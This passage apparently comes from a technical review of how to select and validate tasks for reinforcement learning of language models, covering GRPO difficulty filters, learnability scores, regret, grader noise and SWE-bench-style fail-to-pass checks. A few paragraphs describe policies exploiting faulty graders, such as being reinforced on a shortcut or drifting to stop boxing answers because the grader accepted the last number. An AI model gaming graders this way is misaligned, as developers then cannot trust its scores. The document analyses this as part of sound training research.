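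The bound does not always hold. For p = 0.5 and β = 1, D is 0.120, which is below the right-hand side of 0.125. The variance term is an approximation to D that is accurate when β is large. D itself peaks at p = β − 1/(e^(1/β) − 1), which is a pass rate of 42% for β = 1 and 10% for β = 0.1. Developers usually set β well below 1, so D is largest for much harder tasks than the approximation suggests. D also measures how far the ideal policy is from the initial model, and a large distance doesn't mean that a few updates will cover much of it. The derivation does support discarding tasks that always pass or always fail, but the case for a band around 50% has to rest on experiments.

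For their main experiment, Bae and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B on 1,100 worked solutions and then trained it with GRPO, using 16 tasks per update and 16 attempts per task. The table shows the average score on five mathematics benchmarks for each balanced band. The two middle columns show the chance, calculated from the binomial distribution, that a band keeps a group from a task whose true pass rate is 50% or 20%.

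| Band of pass rates | Passes needed | Groups kept at 50% | Groups kept at 20% | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0–16 of 16 | 100% | 100% | 26.3 |
| Above 0, below 1 | 1–15 | over 99% | 97% | 27.3 |
| Above 0.1, below 0.9 | 2–14 | over 99% | 86% | 28.4 |
| Above 0.2, below 0.8 | 4–12 | 98% | 40% | 29.8 |
| Above 0.3, below 0.7 | 5–11 | 92% | 20% | 30.1 |
| Above 0.4, below 0.6 | 7–9 | 55% | 3% | 29.9 |

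Discarding only zero-variance groups added 1.0 point, while keeping only the band from 0.3 to 0.7 added 3.8. On a 7-billion-parameter model, the same filters added 0.3 and 2.2 points. If these differences are real, most of the benefit comes from discarding mixed groups that GRPO could have learned from, which the zero-advantage argument doesn't explain.

Bae and colleagues also tried skewed bands, which cut off only the hard end or only the easy end. These scored between 23.8 and 25.9, all below plain GRPO. The filter that discarded only the groups with no passes scored 24.9, and the one that discarded only the groups with no failures scored 24.2. These two results are odd because each filter replaces groups that have no accuracy signal with groups that may have some, which should help a little or do nothing. The rewards also included small terms for format and language, so the discarded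 groups still carried some information, but chance variation between runs is a more likely explanation. If chance can move the average by one or two points, the gain from discarding zero-variance groups alone is too small to count as evidence, and only the narrow bands produced gains large enough to consider. Gains on individual benchmarks also need caution, since the ten-point gain on AIME that Bae and colleagues highlight for the smaller model is three problems out of thirty.

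The same experiment supports measuring pass rates during training. When Bae and colleagues filtered only once, before training, and kept tasks that the initial model passed at a rate between 0.2 and 0.8, the final score was 26.3, the same as with no filter. Using a larger model's pass rates instead gave 28.4, and filtering during training gave 29.8. The batches selected during training became harder for the initial model as the run went on but stayed about equally hard for the model being trained.

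A narrow band needs more attempts to fill each batch. As the table shows, the band from 0.4 to 0.6 rejects nearly half the groups even when a task's true pass rate is 50%. With this band, the policy beat plain GRPO's best validation result in less than half as many updates, but the extra sampling could make the whole run considerably longer. Bae and colleagues report that filtering also reached plain GRPO's best result in fewer hours, but they didn't compare runs with the same number of generated tokens.

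### Choosing tasks before sampling them

A developer can avoid generating attempts that will be discarded by predicting which groups will have zero variance. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2025) observed in *Act Only When It Pays* that a task uninformative in one pass through the data is likely to remain so for the next few. Their method, GRESO, therefore skips such tasks before sampling. The persistence is expected from the formula for mixed groups, because a task with a very low pass rate usually gives a zero-variance group until the policy improves. A skipped task might become solvable later, so a method of this kind needs to retry skipped tasks now and then.

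Singh and colleagues tested several ways of choosing tasks on models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. To equalize compute, they gave every method the same budget of generated tokens, including those in discarded attempts. They also compared results at equal training time. They wrote down their hypotheses and main comparisons before each study, and repeated each comparison with many random seeds because they expected gains about as small as the variation between runs.

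Their main filter works without generating any text. For each update, it draws 24 candidate tasks and predicts the policy's pass rate on each, using a simple regression on the policy's internal state after it has read the task. The policy then trains on the six tasks whose predicted pass rates are nearest 50% and on two others chosen at random. For the same number of tokens, the filter raised accuracy on unseen MATH problems by 1.7 percentage points on Qwen3-0.6B (95% interval 1.2 to 2.1, over 54 seeds) and by 0.8 points on Qwen2.5-1.5B (0.4 to 1.1, over 60 seeds). The other four models showed no significant gain on the same pool of tasks. Making the predictions takes time, and for the same training time the gains were 1.0 and 0.5 points.

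These gains are small, but they are better established than most in this literature. They reappeared on fresh seeds and on 1,543 problems that none of the earlier studies had used. Singh and colleagues also ruled out the possibility that the filter helps only by moving through the pool faster, since it draws 24 tasks for every eight it uses and so goes through the pool three times as fast as plain GRPO. When they chose eight of the same 24 candidates at random, the policy did no better than plain GRPO on Qwen2.5-1.5B and significantly worse than the filter on both models.

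A filter similar to GRESO uses less compute by predicting each task's pass rate from the last group sampled for that task. On Qwen2.5-1.5B it gained 0.6 points. It has no information about a task until the policy has trained on that task, so it averaged 1.9 points below the regression filter during the first half of the budget, but their final scores were close.

The usual explanation for such gains is that the policy trains on more mixed groups. Singh and colleagues tested this by varying the filter's target pass rate. The table shows their results for Qwen3-0.6B over 18 seeds.

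| Selection | All attempts fail | All attempts pass | Mixed groups | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 36% | 14% | 50% | 44.0% |
| Random choice of candidates | 35% | 14% | 50% | 44.7% |
| Predictions nearest 50% | 24% | 15% | 61% | 46.4% |
| Predictions nearest 85% | 15% | 34% | 51% | 46.4% |

The filter aimed at 85% raised accuracy as much as the filter aimed at 50%, although it produced hardly any more mixed groups than plain GRPO. In other settings, the share of mixed groups rose by 8 points or more without any gain in accuracy. When Singh and colleagues aimed the filter at 25%, so that it chose harder tasks, accuracy did not differ significantly from plain GRPO on either model. It was 2.8 points below the filter aimed at 50% on Qwen3-0.6B and 1.0 point below on Qwen2.5-1.5B.

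Singh and colleagues propose that a filter targeting a 50% pass rate helps when the candidate tasks' average predicted pass rate is below 50%, because the filter then moves training toward easier tasks. The filter produced a significant gain in four of the five settings that met this condition and in none of the seven that didn't. They formed the hypothesis after seeing the first results, but then made six predictions in advance, and five were correct. Four of those five were that the filter would bring no gain or a smaller one, which were fairly safe predictions because most settings showed no gain. The tests that changed only the filter's target are the most informative. They predicted one gain outside the Qwen family, on Llama-3.2-1B, and it did not appear.

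These results fit poorly with those Bae and colleagues got from skewed bands, where keeping only the easier groups gave the worst score. The two experiments used different models, tasks and filters, but the comparison over 18 seeds deserves more weight than differences of a point or two between individual settings.

The filter mainly speeds up learning. On both models where it helped, the policy reached plain GRPO's final accuracy with 78% of the tokens. When Singh and colleagues doubled the training budget on Qwen3-0.6B, the filter's lead shrank from 1.9 points to 0.5, too small to distinguish from zero. Doubling plain GRPO's learning rate on the same model gave as large a gain as the filter. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, a constant doubled rate hurt, but a rate that started at double and fell to zero brought plain GRPO within half a point of the filter. A developer who compares a filter with a poorly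 tuned baseline may therefore credit the filter with a gain that a better learning rate could also produce.

Over twelve pairs of runs on Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-1.7B, dynamic sampling finished 1.8 points behind plain GRPO at equal tokens (interval 0.8 to 2.7), because the discarded attempts used up part of the token budget. This was a secondary comparison, and Singh and colleagues didn't tune the learning rate for it. Dynamic sampling makes fewer and less noisy updates, so a higher learning rate might have narrowed the gap.

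The comparisons that favour discarding groups after sampling don't count the extra tokens it requires. An advantage per update is plausible, and part of it is automatic because each update uses more attempts. Any advantage in training time depends on whether the hardware has spare capacity, as *DAPO* reports its hardware did. When both methods use the same number of tokens, the evidence favours choosing tasks in advance, with gains of one or two points on some small models and none on others. None of these studies makes this equal-token comparison on a model as large as the 32-billion-parameter model in *DAPO*.

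### Using the groups instead of discarding them

An algorithm can also keep zero-variance groups and give them an advantage that doesn't come from comparing attempts. It can make every token of an all-pass group more likely and every token of an all-fail group less likely, and use the ordinary formula for mixed groups. It can also adjust the size of each token's change according to the policy's entropy, which measures how uncertain the policy was when it chose that token. Every attempt then contributes to training, and the developer doesn't have to sample replacements.

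A second reward can serve the same purpose. If all eight answers are correct, a length term still lets the algorithm favour the shorter ones. Singh and colleagues included a length term in some early runs, and it led some policies to gradually stop boxing their answers, because the grader accepted the last number in a response when there was no boxed answer. A grader that accepted only boxed answers removed this drift without lowering accuracy.

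Learning from all-fail groups requires more trust in the grader than GRPO does. The moto task described earlier, whose statement lacked a necessary sentence, produced an all-fail group. Under GRPO, such a task only wastes compute. An algorithm that penalises all-fail groups would push the policy away from all eight attempts, including any that were reasonable readings of the incomplete statement. Similarly, on an exploitable task, an algorithm that rewards all-pass groups would keep reinforcing a shortcut even after every attempt uses it, which is when GRPO stops.

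GRPO gets no learning signal from a group in which every attempt has the same reward, so it is partly protected against graders that reject everything. The protection ends when one attempt happens to pass the faulty test, because the update then reinforces that attempt over the other seven, even if some of them are correct.

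## Learnability as a measure of useful difficulty

Learnability gives each task a score, so a developer can rank tasks and train on the highest-scoring ones, whereas a difficulty band only keeps or drops each task. The score is p(1 − p), where p is the policy's pass rate. It is 0 for a task that the policy always or never passes, 0.09 at a pass rate of 10% or 90%, and 0.25, its maximum, at 50%.

The same expression is the variance of a pass-or-fail reward. The variance of a reward r is the mean of r² minus the square of the mean of r. Since r is either 0 or 1, r² equals r, so both means are p and the variance is p − p². Learnability therefore measures how inconsistent the rewards are. The idea that inconsistent rewards mark a useful task comes from work on simulated robots and mazes, where a program can check success exactly.

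### Goals of intermediate difficulty and regret

Florensa, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Automatic Goal Generation for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, trained a simulated four-legged robot to walk to any position it was given. The robot earned a reward only on arrival, so at first it earned nothing for most goals. The researchers therefore trained it on goals of intermediate difficulty, which it reached in 10% to 90% of its attempts, and used a second network to generate more goals like them. Any lower limit below 25% and any upper limit above 75% gave about the same result. The method assumes that if a goal can be reached at all, some policy can reach it reliably.

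Later work generalised this from goals to whole environments. In unsupervised environment design, the developer supplies an environment with adjustable features, such as the positions of walls in a maze, and an algorithm chooses which settings, called levels, to train on. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) describes how two simpler approaches fail. Random settings rarely produce an interesting maze, and an adversary that tries to minimise the agent's reward builds mazes whose goal is walled off.

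Their alternative is to look for levels with high regret. Regret is the reward the best possible policy would earn on a level minus the reward the current policy earns. Regret is zero on an impossible level, where even the best policy earns nothing, and on a level the agent has mastered. On a solvable level with a pass-or-fail reward, it is 1 − p.

Calculating regret exactly requires the best policy for every level, and having those policies would make training unnecessary. Dennis and colleagues' method, PAIRED, uses a second agent in place of the best policy. Both agents attempt each level several times, and the estimated regret is the second agent's best reward minus the first agent's average reward. The algorithm that builds the levels receives this difference as its reward, so it gets no reward for a level that neither agent can solve.

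Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel (2020), in *Prioritized Level Replay*, do without the second agent. Their agent, like many in reinforcement learning, predicts its own future reward, and their method scores each level by the average size of the prediction errors. They reason that an agent's results vary at the limit of its ability, so it predicts them badly, whereas it correctly predicts failure on a hopeless level. The method replays high-scoring levels and also levels it has not scored recently. It improved performance on unseen levels in 10 of the 16 games in Procgen, a benchmark of generated video games. *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (2021) connected this kind of replay to the theory of regret.

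### Sampling For Learnability

In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) tested whether two such scores, both common approximations of regret, identify the levels that an agent sometimes solves. Positive value loss averages the prediction errors where the outcome was better than expected. MaxMC subtracts the agent's predicted reward from the highest reward it has earned on the level. They scored 2,500 levels of JaxNav, a simulation of robots that navigate by laser range readings, with 250 levels in each tenth of the range of success rates.

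According to the paper's abstract, the approximations correlate with success rate and not with regret, but the detailed results are more mixed. MaxMC had a slight correlation with success rate and none with learnability. Positive value loss had a weak correlation with learnability, but its scores were so scattered that many mastered levels ranked alongside useful ones. Rutherford and colleagues suspect that both scores track learnability poorly because the agent sees only a small part of its surroundings and can't estimate its future reward well.

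Their own method, Sampling For Learnability, measures the success rate directly. With the default settings it works as follows:

1. Generate 5,000 random levels and run the current policy on each for 2,000 time steps.
2. Calculate each level's success rate p and its learnability p(1 − p).
3. Keep the 1,000 levels with the highest learnability.
4. Update the policy 50 times, each time on 256 levels, half of them from the kept set and half newly generated.
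5. Repeat from the first step with the updated policy.

To evaluate an agent, the researchers ran it ten times on each of 10,000 random solvable levels and selected the levels where it did worst. Because those low scores were partly bad luck, they ran the agent on those levels again and reported the new success rate. On JaxNav with one robot, all methods had similar average success, but Sampling For Learnability did better on the worst levels. The same was true on the maze benchmark Minigrid, where most methods did about equally well on hand-designed test mazes. Sampling For Learnability also did best on JaxNav with several robots and on XLand-Minigrid, which generates a large variety of tasks. In the experiments with several robots, it made as many policy updates as the other methods but used more simulation. In the single-robot and XLand-Minigrid experiments, the researchers gave it fewer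 updates to compensate for the extra simulation.

One comparison, on JaxNav with one robot, tested regret separately from its approximations. The researchers removed every unsolvable level and ranked the rest by 1 − p, which is close to true regret. This was the only method to match Sampling For Learnability on both the worst levels and the hand-designed ones. When they left the unsolvable levels in, the same ranking did poorly because it put those levels first. Learnability therefore has a practical advantage over regret, since it gives a level with no successes a score of zero and doesn't require knowing whether the level is solvable.

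### What reward variance implies about learning

Tzannetos, Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Proximal Curriculum for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, derive the score from a very simple model of learning. The policy chooses between two actions, only one of which succeeds, and it picks the right one with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ))

where θ is the number that training adjusts. The slope of this curve is p(1 − p), so an average training step changes θ by an amount proportional to p(1 − p). The policy moves fastest toward the right action when p is 50%. At low p it rarely earns a reward to learn from, and at high p little is left to change. The model gives each task its own θ, so practice on one task has no effect on any other. Developers of language models hope for the opposite, because they want training on one problem to help with others.

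*LILO* (Foster, Sims et al., 2025) proves a more general result. The expected improvement from one small update is roughly the learning rate times the squared length of the gradient, which is the direction in which the update moves the policy. Under some assumptions about the tokens' contributions, this squared length is at most p(1 − p) times a factor that depends on the policy. Under this upper bound, a task with little variance can't produce much improvement, but a task with high variance may produce a lot, a little or none. The theorem therefore doesn't establish the paper's conclusion that prioritising learnability maximises expected improvement.

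The theorem also depends on the training algorithm. Foster and colleagues show that when an algorithm divides advantages by the standard deviation, as GRPO does, p(1 − p) no longer appears in the bound. The argument then justifies excluding only tasks with zero variance. Bae and colleagues derived p(1 − p) differently, but their inequality does not hold for every pass rate, as described earlier.

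The experiments by Singh and colleagues also count against treating the score as a precise ranking. On Qwen3-0.6B, their filter helped when it targeted a pass rate of 85% but gave no significant gain at 25%, even though learnability is lower at 85% (0.13) than at 25% (0.19).

### Learnability in reasoning training

Foster and colleagues adapted the method to mathematics problems. For each update, their system draws four times as many questions as it needs, samples eight attempts at each, and trains on the quarter with the highest learnability. With eight attempts, the score has only five possible values, so the ranking is coarse. Unlike Sampling For Learnability, the system selects new questions for every update. When the researchers kept a set of learnable questions and refreshed it only occasionally, the model badly overfitted to it.

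They tested the selection with GRPO, PPO and VinePPO. PPO estimates expected reward with a second network, and VinePPO estimates it by sampling many continuations of each partial solution. The PPO and VinePPO experiments used Rho-1B, a one-billion-parameter model, and the GRPO experiment used Qwen2.5-1.5B. The last column shows how many times fewer updates the model needed with selection to match its best accuracy without selection.

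| Algorithm and training data | Accuracy without selection | Accuracy with selection | Fewer updates by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, MATH | 19.1% | 21.8% | 2.5 |
| PPO, GSM8K (school problems) | 51.1% | 53.2% | 1.9 |
| VinePPO, MATH | 22.8% | 24.9% | 3.2 |
| VinePPO, GSM8K | 53.2% | 55.9% | 3.3 |
| GRPO, ORZ57K (mixed mathematics) | 35.5% | 37.1% | 1.5 |

Chance alone could explain any one of the five gains, but all five are in the same direction. Whether selection saves compute depends on the algorithm. VinePPO already generates hundreds of attempts per question, so selection lengthened an update only from 2,000 to 2,050 seconds. Because it also cut the number of updates to a third, training time fell by nearly as much. With PPO, selection quadrupled the number of attempts per update and lengthened an update from 220 to 280 seconds. PPO with selection matched ordinary PPO on MATH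 in about half the time but needed 1.6 times as many attempts. The same calculation gives about 2.7 times as many attempts for GRPO, which is not worthwhile if generating attempts uses most of the compute.

The benefits also shrank after extensive training. Toward the end of the VinePPO run on GSM8K, the model passed nearly 95% of the training questions, but its accuracy on test questions stayed below 60%. The researchers had to double the candidate pool to find enough learnable questions. They also tried to improve Oat-Zero-1.5B, which had already undergone extensive reinforcement learning, on its original training data. Many questions still had high learnability, but training on them barely raised accuracy.

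### Generating tasks at the right difficulty

If a fixed pool runs out of learnable tasks, a developer can generate new ones. Absolute Zero (Zhao et al., 2025) trains one model both to propose tasks and to solve them. The reward for proposing a task is 1 − p, where p is the share of the model's attempts that pass, but it is zero if all or none of them pass. In R-Zero (Huang et al., 2025), the proposer's reward is 1 − 2|p − ½|, which is highest when p is 50%. R-Zero has no answer key, so p is the share of the solver's answers that match its most common answer. The proposer therefore gets the highest reward when half the answers match, whether the question is hard or merely ambiguous.

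Faro, Bogunovic and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Learning*, use puzzle generators with adjustable settings, such as the number of dice in a probability problem. A level is one combination of settings. Their system keeps a set of levels and scores each problem by the same rule as Absolute Zero:

score = 1 − s/n if s is at least 1, and 0 if s is 0

Here, s is the number of passes in n attempts. Faro and colleagues call this score regret, since it treats a problem as fully solvable once any attempt passes. A level's score is the average over its recent problems. The system trains mostly on high-scoring levels and creates new levels by changing one setting of an existing level or by choosing all settings at random.

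In their longest comparison, they trained Qwen3-4B-Base on dice problems for 500 updates. The table shows average accuracy over four runs on levels the model had not trained on.

| Choice of levels | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Fixed set, chosen at random | 31.9% |
| Fixed set, chosen by score | 31.2% |
| By score, plus random new levels | 33.5% |
| At random, plus altered copies of existing levels | 47.1% |
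| By score, plus altered copies | 62.5% |
| By score, plus both kinds of new level | 71.8% |

Choosing levels by score from a fixed set did not improve results. Most of the improvement came from altering existing levels, which gave the model slightly harder problems, and the score was then useful for choosing which levels to alter. Dynamic sampling, given the same total number of attempts, reached 25.4%. On three other kinds of puzzle, trained for only 200 updates, the full method beat the best alternative by about four to six points. All these puzzles have exact checkers, so the experiments don't show how grading errors would affect the score.

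### A grader that flips a coin

Suppose a grader ignores the attempt and passes or fails it at random with equal probability. Every policy then has a 50% pass rate, which gives the task the maximum learnability of 0.25. A group of eight attempts almost always contains both passes and failures, so GRPO updates the policy nearly every time the task appears. But because the reward doesn't depend on the attempt, any given behaviour gets positive and negative advantages equally often over many groups, and the updates cancel out. GRPO's clipping, which limits how far one update can change a token's probability, can leave a systematic push, but this push contains no information about the task. The policy learns nothing about the task, and each update adds noise to the batch.

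Foster and colleagues give the example of a question about whether a coin just landed heads or tails. A survey of agents that set their own goals, *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2020), notes that measures of intermediate difficulty are sensitive to randomness in the environment. In the earlier work, Florensa and colleagues avoided this problem by assuming that every reachable goal can be reached reliably, and Rutherford and colleagues avoided it by considering only deterministic tasks.

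Exact regret would correctly give the coin-flip task a score of zero, because the best possible policy passes half the time, as the current one does. Tzannetos and colleagues' full score, p(p* − p), where p* is the best attainable success rate, is also zero for this task. It becomes p(1 − p) only when p* is 1. But p* is usually unknown, and the estimates of regret fail in the same way as learnability. PAIRED subtracts the first agent's average from the second agent's best result. After several coin flips the best result is almost certainly a pass, so the estimate is about 0.5. Faro and colleagues' score is also about 0.5, and it never falls, because practice doesn't raise the pass rate.

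Real graders are rarely this bad, but partial randomness has a similar effect. Let t be the true success rate, and let a and b again be the grader's error rates on wrong and correct attempts. If the errors are random, learnability splits into two parts:

p(1 − p) = (1 − a − b)² t(1 − t) + [t b(1 − b) + (1 − t) a(1 − a)]

The first part comes from differences between correct and wrong attempts, and the part in square brackets is grader noise. If the policy solves the task half the time and the grader misjudges 30% of both correct and wrong attempts, learnability is still 0.25, but only 0.04 of it comes from differences in correctness. If the policy never solves the task and the grader accepts a fifth of wrong attempts, learnability is 0.16, all of it from grader noise.

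When grading errors follow a pattern, the policy can learn something other than what the developer intended. The pandas task that required one exact warning sentence has an estimated learnability of 0.19, but the variance came from whether the policy happened to reproduce that sentence. An exploitable task can likewise have a middling pass rate because the policy finds the exploit in only some of its attempts.

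### Learning progress and reducible loss

Learning progress is the change in an agent's performance on a task over time. A task with steady results, whether good or bad, shows no progress. Jiang and colleagues compared their method with TSCL, an approach based on learning progress that favours levels whose recent rewards have the steepest slope. Rewards on the coin-flip task have an average slope of zero, so on average this measure gives the task no priority.

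Progress is much harder to measure than a pass rate. If a developer samples eight attempts at a task with a pass rate near 50%, and later samples eight more, the difference between the two pass rates has a standard error of 25 percentage points. Detecting a five-point improvement requires a standard error of about 2.5 points, which would take 800 attempts each time. Measuring progress is more practical for a whole category of tasks, where many attempts contribute to one estimate. A progress measure can also miss a task that the policy has only just become able to learn, because no progress has occurred yet.

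Reducible loss takes a different approach to noise. Mindermann, Brauner and colleagues (2022), in *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable*, developed it for supervised learning, in which a model learns to predict given labels. A model's loss on an example is high when it assigns the correct label a low probability. Picking examples with high loss avoids those that the model has already learned, but in the researchers' controlled experiments it mostly picked examples whose labels they had corrupted. Their method, RHO-LOSS, first trains a small model on separate data. It then scores each training example as

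reducible loss = current model's loss − small model's loss

An example that the current model has learned scores low because the first term is small. A randomly mislabelled example has a high first term, but the small model can't predict the wrong label either, so the terms largely cancel. For a coin flip, the best either model can do is assign each side 50%, so the score is zero. On Clothing-1M, a dataset of over a million web images with unreliable labels, training with RHO-LOSS needed 18 times fewer updates than ordinary training and ended with 2% higher accuracy. The small model was only 62% accurate, so the method doesn't require an expert reference. *Prioritizing Samples in Reinforcement Learning with Reducible Loss* (2022) applies the idea to reinforcement learning.

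A counterpart for filtering language-model tasks would compare the policy's pass rate with that of a similar model trained on other tasks. If the other model passes more often, the task is probably learnable. If both pass half the time, the task may be random or hard for both. Training a second model takes more compute, and the comparison detects only unpredictable errors. If many tasks have the same fault in their tests, the second model can learn to satisfy the faulty tests, and its higher pass rate will make the tasks look learnable.

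### Tasks with very low pass rates

Learnability gives little weight to rare successes. A task with a pass rate of 1% scores about 0.01, compared with a maximum of 0.25. This may be a mistake if the aim is to teach new abilities. A policy that passes a task half the time can already do it, and training on that task mostly makes the policy more reliable. When the pass rate is 1%, the successful attempt may contain a step that the policy almost never takes, and reinforcing that step could help the policy solve other problems.

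Some developers favour harder tasks. Foster and colleagues report that Kimi-1.5, a 2025 language model, was trained on questions sampled in proportion to 1 − p. Faro and colleagues' score is highest when exactly one attempt in a group passes. Averaged over many groups of eight attempts, it peaks at a pass rate of about 26%, and at 5% it is 44% of its maximum, compared with 19% for learnability. They also changed GRPO's formula to divide by the average absolute deviation instead of the standard deviation, which raises the advantage of the only passing attempt in a group of eight from +2.65 to +4.

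There are two practical reasons to give rare successes less weight. First, most groups of attempts at a task the policy rarely solves contain no passes, so finding one takes a lot of compute. Second, grader errors matter more when true successes are rare. If the policy solves a task 1% of the time and the grader accepts 1% of wrong attempts, about half of all passes are false positives. A score that favours rare passes, or a formula that amplifies them, also favours these errors.

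Another reply is that the policy can reach hard tasks by way of easier ones. Jiang and colleagues expected an agent to fail on levels beyond its ability until it had learned useful behaviour on levels at its limit. Faro and colleagues' dice experiment fits this account. Their model reached 73% on hard levels and 21% on the hardest, while the standard methods stayed below 5.5% on both. But their score also favours rare successes, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the benefit came from gradual steps and how much from harder problems. It also relied on a generator that could produce intermediate steps. A pool of software bugs or research problems may have no easier versions of its hardest tasks.

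The objection is strongest when the developer already knows that a task is solvable and that its grader is sound. A low pass rate then shows only that the task is difficult, so the developer has less reason to avoid the hardest tasks. In Rutherford and colleagues' experiment, ranking by 1 − p worked as well as ranking by learnability once the unsolvable levels were removed. A short program can check whether a maze has a path to the goal, but showing that a solution exists takes more work for most language-model tasks.

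## Showing that a task can be solved: fail-before, pass-after checks

A task is solvable if some honest attempt can earn the full reward, given the statement, tools and limits that the policy will have. As evidence of this, developers check that the grader accepts a known solution, such as the gold patch of a code task, or a strong model's attempt.

A known solution may contain information that the task statement leaves out. For example, the gold patch for the pandas task described earlier includes a warning sentence that nobody could get from the issue. A strong model works from the statement, so if it solves the task, the statement was sufficient. But its pass may be a false positive, so a developer who relies on it has to check the attempt itself.

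A task may still be solvable even if no model solves it or its gold patch fails. *SWE-rebench V2* (Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues, 2026) describes a collection of 32,079 coding tasks whose gold patches all pass. Seven strong models each attempted 300 of these tasks three times. The best of them, Claude Opus 4.5, solved 32.7% of the tasks at least once, so a developer who relied on its attempts would have discarded about two thirds of the sample, even though every task had a known solution. A failing gold patch is also weak evidence that a task is impossible, because the environment may be at fault. To show that a task is impossible, a developer needs a specific reason, such as a missing diagram or two tests that contradict each other.

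### Validating a code task step by step

The standard procedure comes from *SWE-bench* (2023), a benchmark of real GitHub issues. It starts from pull requests, which are sets of changes that programmers propose to a project. Badertdinov and colleagues' version covers 20 programming languages and works as follows:

1. Find a pull request that the project accepted, that resolved an issue and that changed at least one test. Split it into a test patch, which contains the changes to test files, and the gold patch, which contains the rest.
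2. Build the environment. A coding agent works out how to install the project and run its tests, and the pipeline saves the result as a container image, a packaged system that runs the same way on any machine.
3. Apply the test patch to the original code, run all the project's tests and record each result.
4. Apply the gold patch as well and run all the tests again.
5. Keep the task if at least one test failed in step 3 and passed in step 4.
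6. Carry out the runs three times and discard the task if any test's result changes.

Small mistakes in these steps can make a good task look broken. In a compiled language such as C++, the pipeline must rebuild the program after applying the gold patch. Otherwise the tests run on the old version and the patch seems to have no effect.

As a small example, suppose a library has a function `average` that divides the sum of a list by its length. An issue complains that an empty list causes a confusing division error and asks for a clear error instead. The gold patch makes the function raise a `ValueError`, one of Python's standard error types, when the list is empty. The project then has four tests:

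| Test | Original code | With the gold patch | Role in grading |
|---|---|---|---|
| The average of 2 and 4 is 3 | pass | pass | pass-to-pass |
| An empty list raises a `ValueError` | fail | pass | fail-to-pass |
| A sample file downloads correctly | fail | fail | none, because the sandbox has no internet access |
| A million numbers take under a second | pass in two runs of three | pass | none, because it is unstable |

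The first two tests can serve as the grader. An empty patch fails the second test and scores 0, while the gold patch passes both and scores 1. Under Badertdinov and colleagues' rule, the fourth test would disqualify the whole task, but a developer could instead leave that test out of the grader.

*Multi-SWE-bench* (2025), which covers seven languages, adds a run of the original code with its original tests and also records whether a test was skipped or absent. The extra run separates new tests, which are absent from it, from existing tests that the pull request changed. A changed test typically passes in this run, fails once the test patch is applied, and passes again with the gold patch.

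### How many candidates survive

SWE-bench began with about 90,000 pull requests from 12 Python projects and ended with 2,294 tasks, or 2.5%. Multi-SWE-bench kept 2,456 candidates from 39 projects at this stage, and SWE-Gym, described earlier, has 2,438 tasks. Badertdinov and colleagues report the losses at every step:

| Stage | Pull requests left | Projects left |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests collected | 29,511,758 | 145,306 |
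| Includes tests | 8,593,722 | 101,958 |
| Also linked to an issue | 805,598 | 50,797 |
| Project meets the selection rules | 583,809 | 21,692 |
| At least one fail-to-pass test | 41,349 | 4,006 |
| Three model judges find the issue clear enough | 33,049 | 3,701 |
| Same results in three runs | 32,079 | 3,617 |

Only 7% of the candidates that reached the test runs had a fail-to-pass test. Most of the rest were probably lost because installation failed, not because the tasks were unsuitable, since the installation agent had one try per project and succeeded on only about a fifth of projects. In a trial on 103 projects, an agent of the same kind succeeded in 27% of single tries and set up 63% of the projects at least once in ten tries. More tries would therefore recover many of the discarded candidates, but they would also take more machine time, and the main run already used about 26,400 hours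 to build environments.

Losing candidates this way also changes the kind of work in the pool. According to *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (2026), one step in building SWE-bench Verified, a subset of SWE-bench that software engineers screened, removes every pull request that causes installation or runtime errors. Badertdinov and colleagues' pipeline requires a project to fit into a single container, which excludes many systems that depend on several services or an external database. As a result, the policy is trained mostly on projects that are easy to install.

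Some developers avoid searching for suitable pull requests by creating the failure themselves. SWE-smith, as Badertdinov and colleagues describe it, makes tasks by breaking working Python projects until tests fail, so the original code is the known solution. R2E-Gym generates new tests with access to a reference solution. Because the reference solution helped shape those tests, the fact that it passes them is weaker evidence that they would accept other correct solutions.

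### Unstable tests

An unstable test can pass and fail on the same code, for example because it depends on timing. This adds random false negatives to training. Suppose a policy solves a task every time, but an unstable test rejects one correct patch in ten. A group of eight attempts then has a 57% chance of containing at least one rejected patch. When that happens, GRPO steers the policy away from a patch that is as good as the others.

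Running tests three times catches very unstable ones but misses many milder cases. A test that fails one run in ten has a 73% chance (0.9³ + 0.1³) of giving the same result all three times. A developer would need 29 runs for a 95% chance of seeing its result change. SWE-rebench V2 used three runs and removed 970 tasks, or 2.9% of those that reached this step, so the remaining pool probably still contains some unstable tests.

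Model judges can also be unstable. In *Veritas*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) audited the official graders of several benchmarks before using their verdicts to evaluate automatically written graders. One of these benchmarks, MCP-Atlas, tests agents' use of tools and has a model judge score the answers. When the judge scored each answer twice at temperature zero, it changed its verdict on 72 of 500 tasks.

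### When the known solution fails

Running the gold patch often exposes a fault in the developer's own software. Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026), in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, wanted to score a coding agent after each round of revision. The official SWE-bench harness scores only the final patch, so they wrote their own scoring program. When they tested it on gold patches, 23 of the 50 sampled tasks failed. They traced these failures to five causes, all in their own program. Without this test, they would have blamed the model for the failures. They fixed the two causes shared across tasks and assembled a new pool of 55 tasks, but warn that the pool favours projects their program can handle and may therefore be easier than the original benchmark.

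*EvolveNet* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead used the official harness to run the gold patches of 80 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, and all 80 passed. The two teams used different subsets of SWE-bench, so the comparison isn't exact, but it supports the view that the 23 tasks themselves were mostly sound.

Zhang, Bai and colleagues distinguish such setup failures from defects in a task. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a benchmark of command-line work, the reference script failed on 22 of 66 tasks in their setup and produced no verdict on ten more, and the environment for one other task failed to build. They excluded these 33 tasks from their audit without calling them defective. A training developer should also set such tasks aside, whatever the cause, because the policy would have to work in the same broken environment, though the tasks may only need a repair.

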